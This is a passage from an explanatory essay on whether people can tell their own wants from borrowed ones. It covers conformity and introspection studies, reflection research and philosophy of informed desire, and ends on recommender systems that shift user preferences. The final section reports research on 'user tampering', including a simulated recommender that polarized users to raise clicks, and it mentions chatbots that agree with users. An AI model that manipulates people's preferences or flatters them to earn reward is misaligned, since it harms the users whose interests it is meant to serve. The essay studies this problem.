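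The scans are evidence that the men weren't just being agreeable, but they come from only fourteen people. They also don't show what the men valued about a photograph, since remembering that others admired a face may itself be pleasant. Studies of music have had mixed results. In one that Zaki and colleagues discuss, teenagers changed their ratings of songs to match their popularity, but activity in the two areas that track value didn't change. Activity rose instead in areas that the researchers linked to anxiety about rejection. In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues, 2010), 28 adults learned what two expert reviewers thought of pieces of music. This study did find a link between the reviewers' influence and the response of a reward area when people received a token for the music.

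Even a genuine change in liking may not last. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, ran a similar test on Chinese college students. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the students rated 280 faces on an eight-point scale and, after each one, saw a supposed average from 200 other students, which matched their own rating only a quarter of the time. When they rated the faces again after one or three days, their ratings had moved towards the group's, but the researchers found no such shift after seven days or three months.

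Huang and colleagues conclude that the students' private views had changed briefly. This seems plausible, because the students had little to gain by agreeing days later with scores they could no longer see. But one number from strangers is a very weak form of social influence. Ana loves her family and has heard their opinion of medicine for seventeen years. A shift that fades within a week might last if someone renewed it every evening, but researchers can't test this by randomly assigning children to families.

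### One set of songs, eight worlds

Social influence can affect what a crowd chooses more than it affects any one person's ratings. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same mix of visitors, so if a song became a hit in one world and flopped in another, neither its quality nor the audience's taste could explain the difference.

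The researchers ran the experiment twice, first showing the songs in a randomly ordered grid and then in a list ranked from most to least downloaded, which made popularity harder to miss. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that visitors who saw the ranked list had almost a 50% chance of listening to the most popular song and about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle.

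Popular songs therefore became more popular. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song gets them all. In the second experiment, the coefficient was about 0.2 among visitors who couldn't see the counts, and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds.

Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. With 48 songs, the average song received about 2% of downloads. According to a reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a song's share differed by an average of about 1.3 percentage points between worlds in the second experiment. It differed by about 0.4 points between groups of visitors who chose without seeing the download counts.

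A song's quality limited how much chance could affect its success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among visitors who couldn't see the counts. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere. One acoustic ballad, "Life's Mystery", finished in the bottom half in six of the eight ranked worlds. Salganik and Watts later repeated the experiment with 2,930 mostly older people in two new worlds. The ballad came fifth in one and sixth in the other, so the audience's own tastes also mattered.

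The most popular song in a world may therefore not be the one its visitors would have chosen if they had heard them all. But its popularity may not have changed anyone's taste. Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts mainly affected which songs people tried. In their model, a visitor first decides whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it. The model reproduces the original results fairly closely, even though the counts affect only the first decision. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes a version of the experiment with only ten songs, in which researchers found no social influence. Visitors could try every song, so they didn't need the counts to help them choose.

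The counts may still have changed how much people liked the songs, but only slightly. In the second experiment, visitors who saw the counts downloaded 40% of the songs they listened to and gave them an average of 3.31 stars out of five. Visitors who didn't see the counts downloaded 38% and gave them 3.22 stars. People may have liked a song a little more because others did, or the counts may have led them to better songs.

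Other people's votes can also affect how people judge something already in front of them. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site. The researchers gave some comments, chosen at random, a vote for or against as soon as they appeared. Comments that started with a vote in favor were more likely to get further votes in favor. But readers did not simply copy the votes they saw. Comments that started with a vote against them got more votes against, but even more in favor, so the bad start did them no overall harm.

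Ana's family may have influenced her much as the download counts influenced Music Lab's visitors. Her parents could arrange a week at a clinic but not a week with an architect. Once she was at the clinic, their encouragement may have had little effect on how much she liked the work. But a girl with the same tastes, born into a family of architects, might now want to design buildings.

### Explaining one's own behavior

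Music Lab's visitors could see the download counts, but people often have a harder time knowing what influenced them. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) summarizes the classic explanation, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave in 1977. When people say why they did something, they are usually applying a theory, common in their culture, about why people do such things, rather than reporting a cause they have observed in their own minds. An outsider who knew the theory could give the same explanation. In an experiment by Nisbett and a colleague, people estimated how much facts such as someone's looks and academic record had influenced their judgments of that person's intelligence or likeability. Their estimates were highly inaccurate, and no better than those of observers.

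If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people can still explain their behavior correctly when the theory they use happens to fit the case. Someone who says hunger made them irritable is probably right, but a friend could have said the same. The experiment therefore supports the suspicion that Ana's brother could explain her interest in medicine as well as she can.

These theories often leave out other people's influence. Psychologists have found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, but when asked afterwards, they generally deny that the others made any difference. Nolan and colleagues suggest that a ready explanation, such as "it's better to mind your own business", may keep people from noticing the real cause.

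Nolan and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians by telephone to compare people's explanations with their behavior. People rated the importance of four reasons for saving energy on a scale from 1 to 4. They also said how often they tried to save energy, how much they thought it helped in various ways, and how often they thought other people tried. In the table, a correlation of 0 means a belief had no relation to how often people tried to save energy, and 1 would mean a perfect match.

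| Reason | Importance people gave it | Correlation of the matching belief with their own efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment | 3.41 | .06 |
| Benefiting society | 3.17 | .23 |
| Saving money | 3.07 | .03 |
| Other people are doing it | 2.93 | .45 |

People rated others' behavior as the least important reason for saving energy, yet their beliefs about how often others tried to save energy best predicted how often they said they tried themselves. This correlation doesn't show that their neighbors influenced them, because people who save energy may assume that everyone else does too. Nolan and colleagues also asked about people's own efforts and their neighbors' efforts in almost the same words, which may have raised the correlation, since similar questions tend to get similar answers.

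Nolan and colleagues therefore followed the survey with an experiment. They hung messages on doors in San Marcos, California, urging residents to save energy, such as by using fans instead of air conditioning. They randomly assigned each household to receive messages with one of the four reasons or with only the tips. The messages about neighbors included real local figures, for example that 77% of San Marcos residents often used fans. Interviewers later asked residents how much the messages had motivated them. The researchers also had usable meter readings from 271 households that had read the messages.

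During the first month, households that had read about their neighbors used an average of 12.97 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, about 8% less than the 14.17 that the other households used. Both figures take account of how much each household had used beforehand. The table gives the results for each message, with electricity use for the second month, when the summer weather had raised consumption. (Nolan and colleagues print the same averages for both months, but these fit their text only for the second.)

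| Message | How motivating its readers found it (1 to 4) | Daily electricity use, second month (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment | 2.07 | 16.89 |
| Do your part for future generations | 1.99 | 17.52 |
| Tips only | 1.94 | 17.36 |
| Save money | 1.86 | 17.45 |
| Your neighbors are doing it | 1.76 | 16.10 |

In the second month, the households that had read about their neighbors still used the least, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the effect may have been wearing off.

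The message about neighbors worked best, but residents who received it rated it less motivating than other residents rated theirs. This difference was clear only against the message about the environment. The differences from the message about money and from tips alone were small enough to be chance. So people who read about their neighbors probably gave the message no more credit than others gave a list of tips. However, nobody saw more than one kind of message, and someone who cut their electricity use by 8% could reasonably say they had been only slightly motivated.

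### Seeing conformity in others

People do recognize social influence in others. Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, asked 44 Princeton students to rate how much they were affected by sixteen kinds of influence, such as copying a companion's gestures, driving as fast as other drivers or taking political views from the media. A rating of 4 meant as much as the average Princeton student, and the students' ratings averaged 3.69. The difference is small, but students in general can't be less influenced than the average student, so some of them must have been wrong.

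People were more likely to deny an influence if it was undesirable, which suggests that they wanted to look good. But they were also more likely to deny an influence that usually works without people noticing.

Pronin and colleagues then tested whether vanity could explain the whole effect. They asked 40 students why they had bought an iPod, then a fashionable music player. Some students first read that being influenced by friends when buying such things was good because it brings people closer together. The others read that it was bad because it makes people lose their individuality. Students then rated how much they had been influenced, on a scale where 5 meant as much as the average student. The average rating was 3.50 among those who had read that influence was good and 3.10 among those who had read that it was bad, a difference that was not statistically significant. So even students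 who had just read that influence was good thought they were less influenced than others.

Pronin and colleagues blame what they call the introspection illusion. People judge themselves mainly by what they remember thinking, but give more weight to behavior when they judge others. A man who buys the same car as several coworkers may remember comparing engines and never thinking about the coworkers, so he concludes that he chose independently. His neighbor sees only that they all drive the same car. If the coworkers influenced him without his noticing, he won't remember it.

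To test this, the researchers had 44 students vote on eighteen proposals about university life after learning whether a panel of fellow students supported each one. They assigned the panel's positions at random, so a student who ignored them would agree with the panel about nine times. On average, students agreed 10.55 times. They rated the panel's influence on their own votes at 3.07 out of 7, then rated its influence on another participant's votes at 3.61. The researchers had invented this participant, who agreed with the panel exactly as often as the student had. Students said they gave far more weight to their reasoning than to how often they had agreed with the panel when judging themselves, but gave both about the same weight when judging the other participant.

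People's inability to read each other's minds doesn't fully explain the difference. In another experiment, voters wrote down their thoughts about three proposals, and observers read these notes along with the votes. The observers still rated the influence of the voters' parties higher than the voters did, at 4.84 out of 7 compared with 3.97. People even seem to define conformity differently for themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 92 students what it would mean to conform in everyday situations, such as buying jeans. Students who imagined themselves in the situation chose a definition based on thoughts 63% of the time, compared with 38% for those who imagined someone else.

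These experiments show that people judge themselves and others by different standards, but not that they judge others more accurately. If the students in the voting experiment followed the panel on some proposals and ignored it on the rest, they would have had to follow it on about three of the eighteen to average 10.55 agreements. A rating of about 3 out of 7 does not seem too low for that. They may have been roughly right about themselves and too suspicious of the other participant.

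The samples were also small, and all the students were at Princeton or Stanford. For an undergraduate thesis, *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?* (2020), Plowman repeated the iPod experiment with 287 iPhone owners at Appalachian State University. Students who judged their own purchase gave an average rating of 3.56 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant the same as the average student.

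Plowman asked other students to judge a close friend's purchase, and their average rating was 4.01. This helps rule out the possibility that Pronin and colleagues' result only reflects how people tend to judge individuals differently from groups. In an earlier experiment, for example, people thought a bar of soap picked at random from six pleasant ones smelled better than the rest. If this tendency explained the result, students should have thought their friends were unusually independent too. The replication makes it more likely that people see themselves as exceptions, but it covers only one of the five original studies and doesn't test whether introspection is the reason.

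### Learning from others and copying them

Most of the research on whether people notice social influence is about what they do, not what they want. A family in San Marcos may switch to fans but still want the house just as cool. An experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, which Pronin and colleagues mention, comes closer to measuring wants. People's support for policies depended heavily on the position they believed their party had taken. Participants denied that this had influenced them, although they expected it to influence the average Democrat or Republican.

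Other people's choices also carry information. If 77% of residents of a hot town often use fans, fans probably work well enough, and a song with many downloads is more likely than most to be worth hearing. Such facts may change what people believe without changing what they want.

This makes it harder to say that people are wrong about their motives. Suppose a woman in San Marcos tells an interviewer she switched to fans to save money. That may be why she wanted to switch, while her neighbors convinced her that fans were good enough. She has then left out part of the cause but given her reason correctly. Some of the influence that Nolan and colleagues think people failed to detect may be of this kind.

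But people can go wrong by trusting others' choices. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers reversed the true popularity of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Participants had good reason to treat the counts as information, and they could not have discovered that the counts were false by examining their own thoughts.

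None of these studies shows how often people recognize that they copied a want from someone else. Ana would need to know that to judge how far to trust her feeling that medicine was her own idea. Asch reports that every student who gave in to the group underestimated how often he had done so, but the students were recalling answers they had given aloud only minutes earlier. Ana would have to remember seventeen years of conversations, many of which influenced her before she was old enough to have an opinion about careers.

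If Pronin and colleagues are right, she won't discover her parents' influence by trying to remember whether she ever thought about pleasing them. She might learn more by looking at her behavior as her brother would. He may have noticed that she talks about medicine mostly when their parents are in the room.

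## Whether reflection shows people what they want

Thinking hard about medicine and why it appeals to her might show Ana whether she wants it for herself, even if she never finds out how she came to want it. The hope is that a want she only borrowed from her parents will fade and one of her own will survive. Frankfurt's higher-order desires, Watson's calm and honest moment and Christman's test all rely on a hope like this.

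Using reflection to tell people's own wants from borrowed ones is justified only if borrowed wants hold up less well under scrutiny than other wants do. That is hard to test, because researchers rarely know where a want came from. Reflection must also leave the original want in place rather than replace it with a different one. Psychologists have tested this second condition by asking people to think about their reasons and then looking at what they chose.

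### Jams and posters

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated five strawberry jams. Experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, a publisher of videos about experiments. After tasting them all, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 among those who hadn't explained their tastes, but only 0.11 among those who had, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in The MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

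Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students to choose college courses. Those who analyzed their reasons made choices that agreed less with other students' evaluations of the courses, which the study treated as expert opinion. Students who rated every feature of every course also made choices that agreed less with these evaluations, apparently because the rating made the courses seem more alike.

A student who disagrees with experts about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake about what she likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues raise this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), and they had people judge their own choices in their study. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia a Monet poster, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they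 liked or disliked each poster, knowing they wouldn't have to hand in their answers. The rest wrote about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman learned she could take one home. She chose alone from rolled-up copies, so the experimenter couldn't see which one she took.

Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a combined satisfaction score with an average of 0, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. Before choosing, though, the two groups had rated the posters they went on to take equally highly.

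Wilson and colleagues think this happens because people often can't say exactly why they like something, so they mention whatever is plausible and easy to put into words. Someone may love a Monet but, when asked why, find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject. She then changes her opinion to fit what she has said. Weeks later, she has forgotten her reasons and looks at the poster as she normally looks at pictures. The women's notes support the first part of this explanation. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it, although only one woman in the other group took one home. Their ratings then closely followed their reasons.

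The evidence for the second part is weaker. If people regret a choice because their reasons misled them, the women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster should have regretted it most. They were the least satisfied, but the researchers reached only six of them. Women who gave reasons and took a Monet or a Van Gogh were also less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons. That doesn't follow from the explanation, though with so few people it could be chance.

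People might also favor reasons that sound respectable. The poster study doesn't show this, since giving reasons made women less likely to choose a Monet, which is more respectable than a poster of a cat on a rope. But these women were writing only for themselves. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson found that people who expected to justify their choices to others tended to have a stronger preference for compromise options, which are easy to defend. Ana usually has to explain her choices to someone. At dinner, she can more easily say that she wants to help people than that she likes the thought of being the one who knows, and she may end up choosing based on the reason she is used to giving.

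One weakness of the jam study is that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have had trouble remembering the tastes, as The MIT Press Reader points out. Five students in an early version who explained each jam right after tasting it agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove anything. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which lists attempts to repeat findings from the journal that published the study, has no entry for it.

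A related experiment does support the idea that people are swayed by what is easy to say. *Talking about art can alter our appreciation of it* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how Ayumi Yamada showed 129 students two Mondrian paintings, one of a wood and one abstract. Students who first said what they liked about the paintings tended to choose the wood as their favorite, while those who first said what they disliked tended to choose the abstract. Yamada attributes this to people finding more to say about a realistic picture, whether they are praising or criticizing it.

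### Reacting to a coin

If explaining a want can distort it, people might learn more from a reaction they don't have to explain. Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019), in *Catalyzing decisions*, tell the story of a law graduate who couldn't choose between a prestigious job with long hours and a less well-paid one with flexible hours. He listed the pros and cons, asked people for advice and finally tossed a coin. When it came up for the prestigious job, he disliked the result, realized he didn't want that job, and took the other one.

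Jaffé and colleagues suggest that tossing a coin makes people imagine actually getting one of the options, which strengthens feelings that were too faint to notice. They asked 78 people to choose the five courses of an imaginary restaurant meal, with a coin toss before each choice. Half treated the result as a suggestion, and the other half had to ignore it. The first group reported a stronger immediate feeling about which dish they preferred, at 3.85 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.10 for the second group. People in the first group didn't simply follow the coin.

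People who had to ignore the coin may have been reluctant to admit feelings about it, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which everyone watched a die that only sometimes made a suggestion. The difference was smaller (2.65 compared with 1.95), and more than half of the suggestions left people indifferent.

A strong feeling isn't always a good guide to what someone wants. To test whether feelings about a coin toss reflect existing preferences, Jaffé and Greifeneder (2021), in *This outcome feels right!*, had people rate 50 art prints and, at least a week later, choose between pairs of prints they had rated about one point apart. In the largest of the three studies, with 114 people, half saw a coin toss before each choice. Those who saw the toss felt 1.6 points better about the result, on a seven-point scale, when it favored the print they had rated higher. So their reactions did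 reflect a preference they already had.

However, the coin didn't help them act on it. People chose the print they had rated higher about 73% of the time, and those who saw a coin toss did no better than the rest. Most could evidently tell which print they preferred without the coin. A coin might be more helpful to someone who is really stuck, like the law graduate, but these studies didn't select such people.

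Jaffé and colleagues also mention a field experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, in which people facing an important decision used a coin toss as a suggestion about whether to make a change. Those whose toss came up for change were much more likely to make one, and were happier six months later. This may mean that people who hesitate over a change tend to be too cautious, but it doesn't show that the toss helped them learn what they wanted.

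The result of a coin flip doesn't depend on what the person hopes for. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, contrast coin flips with chatbots, which tend to give confident, specific answers and often agree with what the user already seems to think. If Ana asks her assistant to choose between medicine and music, her relief at the answer may just be pleasure that it agreed with her.

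Her reaction to a coin toss would be easier to interpret, but it wouldn't show where her leaning came from. If the coin came up for music and she felt disappointed, it might be because she loves medicine or because she dreads the conversation with her father.

### The fully informed self

Philosophers who appeal to reflection usually ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had properly taken them in, which requires much more than a few minutes with a questionnaire. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a process in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times.

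Brandt expected the process to remove some of the desires people pick up from others. Parents, friends and the media can give people desires that no experience of the thing itself could have given them, and he thought these desires were mistaken. If Ana wants to be a doctor only because of how her parents talk about medicine, and nothing about the work could have made her want to do it, her desire should fade as she learns what doctors do all day.

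But a want can also survive because it is deeply ingrained. If no fact about hospitals could make Ana stop wanting her parents' kind of life, her want would be rational by Brandt's test, however she acquired it. Picturing facts vividly can also remove wants that have nothing wrong with them. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who vividly pictured the other guests' insides during a meal might be too disgusted to eat.

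In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser to the actual person. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two have different needs. A fully informed Ana would have no reason to visit a hospital ward, since she would learn nothing there, but she would probably want the actual Ana to go. A proposal called coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity.

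This works well for Lonnie because he lacks only one fact and already wants to feel better. To advise Ana on a career, her informed self would have to know what it is like to be a surgeon, a jazz pianist and many other things. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could know all of this at once. Descriptions aren't enough, so the informed self would have to live each life, and living one can make it impossible to appreciate another. For example, someone who has lived in many other ways can't find out what it is like to be Amish and never to have known anything else.

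One solution is for the informed self to forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that anyone could take in so many memories at once and stay sane, or judge reliably if they did. The informed self might also see the actual person's life as most people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

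Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that people need particular traits to appreciate particular lives. A cautious person and a reckless one could spend the same year at sea and learn different things from it. No one can be both, so no single adviser could appreciate every life as the person living it would.

Rosati also asks why the actual person should listen to her better-informed self. An Ana who had lived a thousand lives might have little in common with the girl filling in the forms. If she recommended beekeeping, the girl could reasonably feel that she was hearing a stranger's tastes. Calling this stranger a better-informed version of Ana doesn't give her advice any authority. Rosati later suggested that what a person would want under ideal conditions matters only if, when thinking normally, she would care what she would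 want under those conditions.

A defender of the informed self can require only partial information. Ana doesn't need to live every possible life to choose between two university courses, and a month of shadowing doctors would correct some of her most likely mistakes. This is sensible advice, but it gives up the idea that there is one final answer to what she would want on reflection. Shadowing a cheerful family doctor and shadowing an exhausted surgeon could leave her with different preferences, both better informed than her current one.

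### Choices that change the chooser

People can't try out some choices before making them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people what something is like and they couldn't have learned this any other way. Tasting a durian for the first time is an example. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what people care about most. Paul argues that having a first child is usually both.

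Suppose Ana is thirty and has never much wanted children. She can't yet imagine accurately what being a mother would be like, so she can't reliably decide by imagining it. She also expects that having a child would change her priorities, so she doesn't know whether to go by her current preferences or the ones she would have afterwards. Mothers who tell her they wouldn't have it any other way may be sincere, but having children may have caused them to feel that way. Paul suggests that people in Ana's position can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life, and their new preferences, would be like.

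Elizabeth Harman objected that people can know how good an experience is likely to be without knowing what it is like. If Ana has watched ten friends become parents, she has evidence about how parenthood tends to go, and some of those friends were probably much like her. Paul worries that someone who relied entirely on such evidence would be setting aside her own point of view on one of the most personal decisions of her life. Harman's reply makes the decision less uncertain, but it does not settle whose preferences Ana should go by.

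Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people give some weight to the values of their past, present and likely future selves and add up the results, which he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite him and Paul in arguing against AI systems that hold people to their current values.

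In this invented example, each of Ana's selves scores the two options out of ten:

| | Weight | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at twenty | 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| Ana now, at thirty | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Ana at forty | 0.4 | 9 | 6 |

Ana's two scores for age forty come from different possible selves, because she will be a mother by then in one case and childless in the other. Having a child scores (0.1 × 2) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.4 × 9) = 5.8, and not having one scores 6, so she should decide against it. If she moved 0.1 of the weight from her present self to her future self, having a child would score 6.3 and she should decide in favor. She can also allow for not knowing how she would feel as a mother by averaging the possible scores. If she thought 9 and 3 were equally likely, she would use 6, and having a child would score only 4.6 with the original weights.

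The result depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to choose them. The sum also works only if a 9 means the same to a mother of forty as it would to a student of twenty. Pettigrew's method treats all of Ana's preferences as hers and leaves her to decide how much each should count, rather than identifying which is really hers.

### The true self and the good self

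People who wonder whether a want is really theirs often ask whether it belongs to their true self. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied how people judge what belongs to someone else's true self. Participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. When a person's views or behavior changed, conservatives and liberals were each more inclined to say that the true self had emerged if their own side would approve of the change. It made no difference whether the behavior came from a belief or a feeling.

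The belief in a good true self doesn't seem to be limited to Americans. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found a similar belief among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

Ana may well judge herself the same way. Suppose she wants to be a doctor partly to relieve suffering and partly because she enjoys being admired. If she asks herself which motive is the real her, she will probably pick the first, even if the second is a stronger reason she goes to chemistry class. When she endorses a want on reflection, she may be reporting what she approves of rather than what motivates her.

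That wouldn't bother Watson, who thinks people act freely when they act on their values. But it makes endorsement a poor way to predict whether Ana will enjoy medicine, or still want to do it when nobody admires her for it. Other people's opinions about who she really is are open to the same doubt. A friend who thinks young people should defy their parents will tend to see her true self in any sign of rebellion, while her grandfather may see it in her sense of duty.

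### When thinking it over helps

Reflection works better for some decisions than others. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that thinking about reasons made people's judgments worse on an intuitive task but better on an analytic one. Wilson and colleagues doubt that anyone would go wrong by explaining why they like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons and those are probably the real ones.

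Knowing the subject seems to help too. In the poster study, giving reasons lowered later satisfaction from 0.21 to −0.54 among women who had taken few art courses, but only from 0.14 to −0.02 among those who had taken more. The samples were too small to be sure of this difference. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well have more consistent opinions about it, so whichever reasons come to mind will agree. They also cite earlier experiments in which people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them didn't change their attitudes in the same way.

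None of this means that people should stop thinking and let their unconscious decide. Some early experiments suggested that distraction led to better choices. In one, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after puzzles distracted them, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the choice. But according to The MIT Press Reader, many researchers failed to repeat this result, and a later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction.

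Choosing a career involves both kinds of task. Ana can work out on paper how much debt she would have, how long the training takes and how likely she is to get in. If she wants medicine because she believes that doctors rarely lack work, she can check whether that is true. Such reasoning can remove a want that rests on a mistake, whether the mistake began with her or with someone else. To find out whether the work absorbs her, she would do better to spend time on a ward and notice how she feels, before anyone asks her why, than to reason about it.

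People are most likely to talk themselves into wanting something more presentable when they know little about their options and have to defend their choice to others whose approval they need. Going over their reasons again may not help. In a study Wilson and colleagues mention, people who analyzed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Waiting a few weeks before committing may help, since the women in the poster study seemed to return to their usual tastes once they stopped thinking about their reasons.

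But the taste that returns is whichever one Ana has had longest. If her parents taught her to admire doctors before she could read, she may still want to be a doctor after thinking carefully and waiting a month.

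## Why a system built to satisfy preferences may change them

Ana's oldest tastes came from her family, but some newer ones may come from the apps on her phone. A recommender has to show her something, and whatever it shows may change what she likes. Its developers usually reward it when she clicks, watches or comes back. If some tastes lead to more clicks than others, the recommender can earn more reward by moving her towards those tastes.

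### One user and two kinds of video

Suppose an app shows Ana one video per round, either a jazz tutorial or a medical student's video diary. She clicks on a jazz tutorial with probability 0.6, however many she has seen. The first time the app shows her a diary, she clicks with probability 0.5. Each diary it shows her raises the probability that she clicks on the next one by 0.05, up to 0.9.

A short-sighted system, which considers only the next click, shows jazz because Ana is more likely to click on it (0.6) than on a diary (0.5). It does the same in every round, because Ana never sees a diary and so never grows to like them. A system that plans all twenty rounds shows only diaries. Her probability of clicking climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first nine rounds, which bring an expected 6.3 clicks, and the other eleven bring an expected 9.9.

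| Rounds | Expected clicks, only jazz | Expected clicks, only diaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

The diaries lose clicks at first and break even in the fifth round, so any system that plans six or more rounds ahead will choose them.

It is hard to say whether this system served Ana well, because her preferences changed as she used it. Suppose her chance of clicking on a video measures how much she values it. At the start, she would have valued twenty diaries at 10 and twenty jazz tutorials at 12, so the system gave her the worse feed. By the end, she values the diaries at 18 and the tutorials still at 12, so it gave her the better one. The 16.2 clicks don't settle the question, because that total combines her responses from before, during and after the change. Anyone who treats her viewing history as a revealed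 preference will conclude that she is keen on medicine.

### Influence that nobody planned

The app's developers designed the system only to get clicks. It came to recommend the diaries because changes in Ana's taste affect how many clicks it gets, just as the length of a video might. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Such a system has an incentive to change a user's interests if it can and if doing so would raise its expected reward. It doesn't need an explicit model of those interests, and most recommenders keep only a record of what users did.

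A system with this incentive may never learn to act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans test whether a system has learned to by comparing its behavior with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. Ana's chance of clicking on a diary would then have stayed at 0.5 and the app would have shown her jazz, so by this test the app tampered with her.

They then trained a simple recommender on five simulated users with different politics. It made thirty recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers programmed users to become more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's. With left-wing users, the recommender first tested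 their reactions, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they were unlikely to click on. Once this had made them more polarized, it showed them left-wing articles. It tampered with the preferences of every user except the centrist.

The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a system can discover such a strategy where one exists. Finding out whether real users change this way requires separate measurements.

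In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the broader claim that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in zdgroff, 2021, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*). Ana fits this description, since her clicks are much easier to predict at a probability of 0.9 than at 0.6. But predictability helps the app only if there is something she reliably clicks on, since a user who predictably ignored everything would generate no clicks.

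Making the system short-sighted would have protected Ana's taste for jazz, but it isn't a general solution. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, because detecting the loss of trust requires looking further ahead. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that plan over a longer period.

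Planning further ahead can also be dangerous, because it can lead a system to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once. A system that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward after the change is higher than the best it could get without the change.

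### A reward function that the AI can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. This model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the AI, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function is supposed to represent what people want, and it stays the same throughout.

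Carroll and colleagues replace it with a whole family of reward functions, and let the AI's actions affect which one the person has. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
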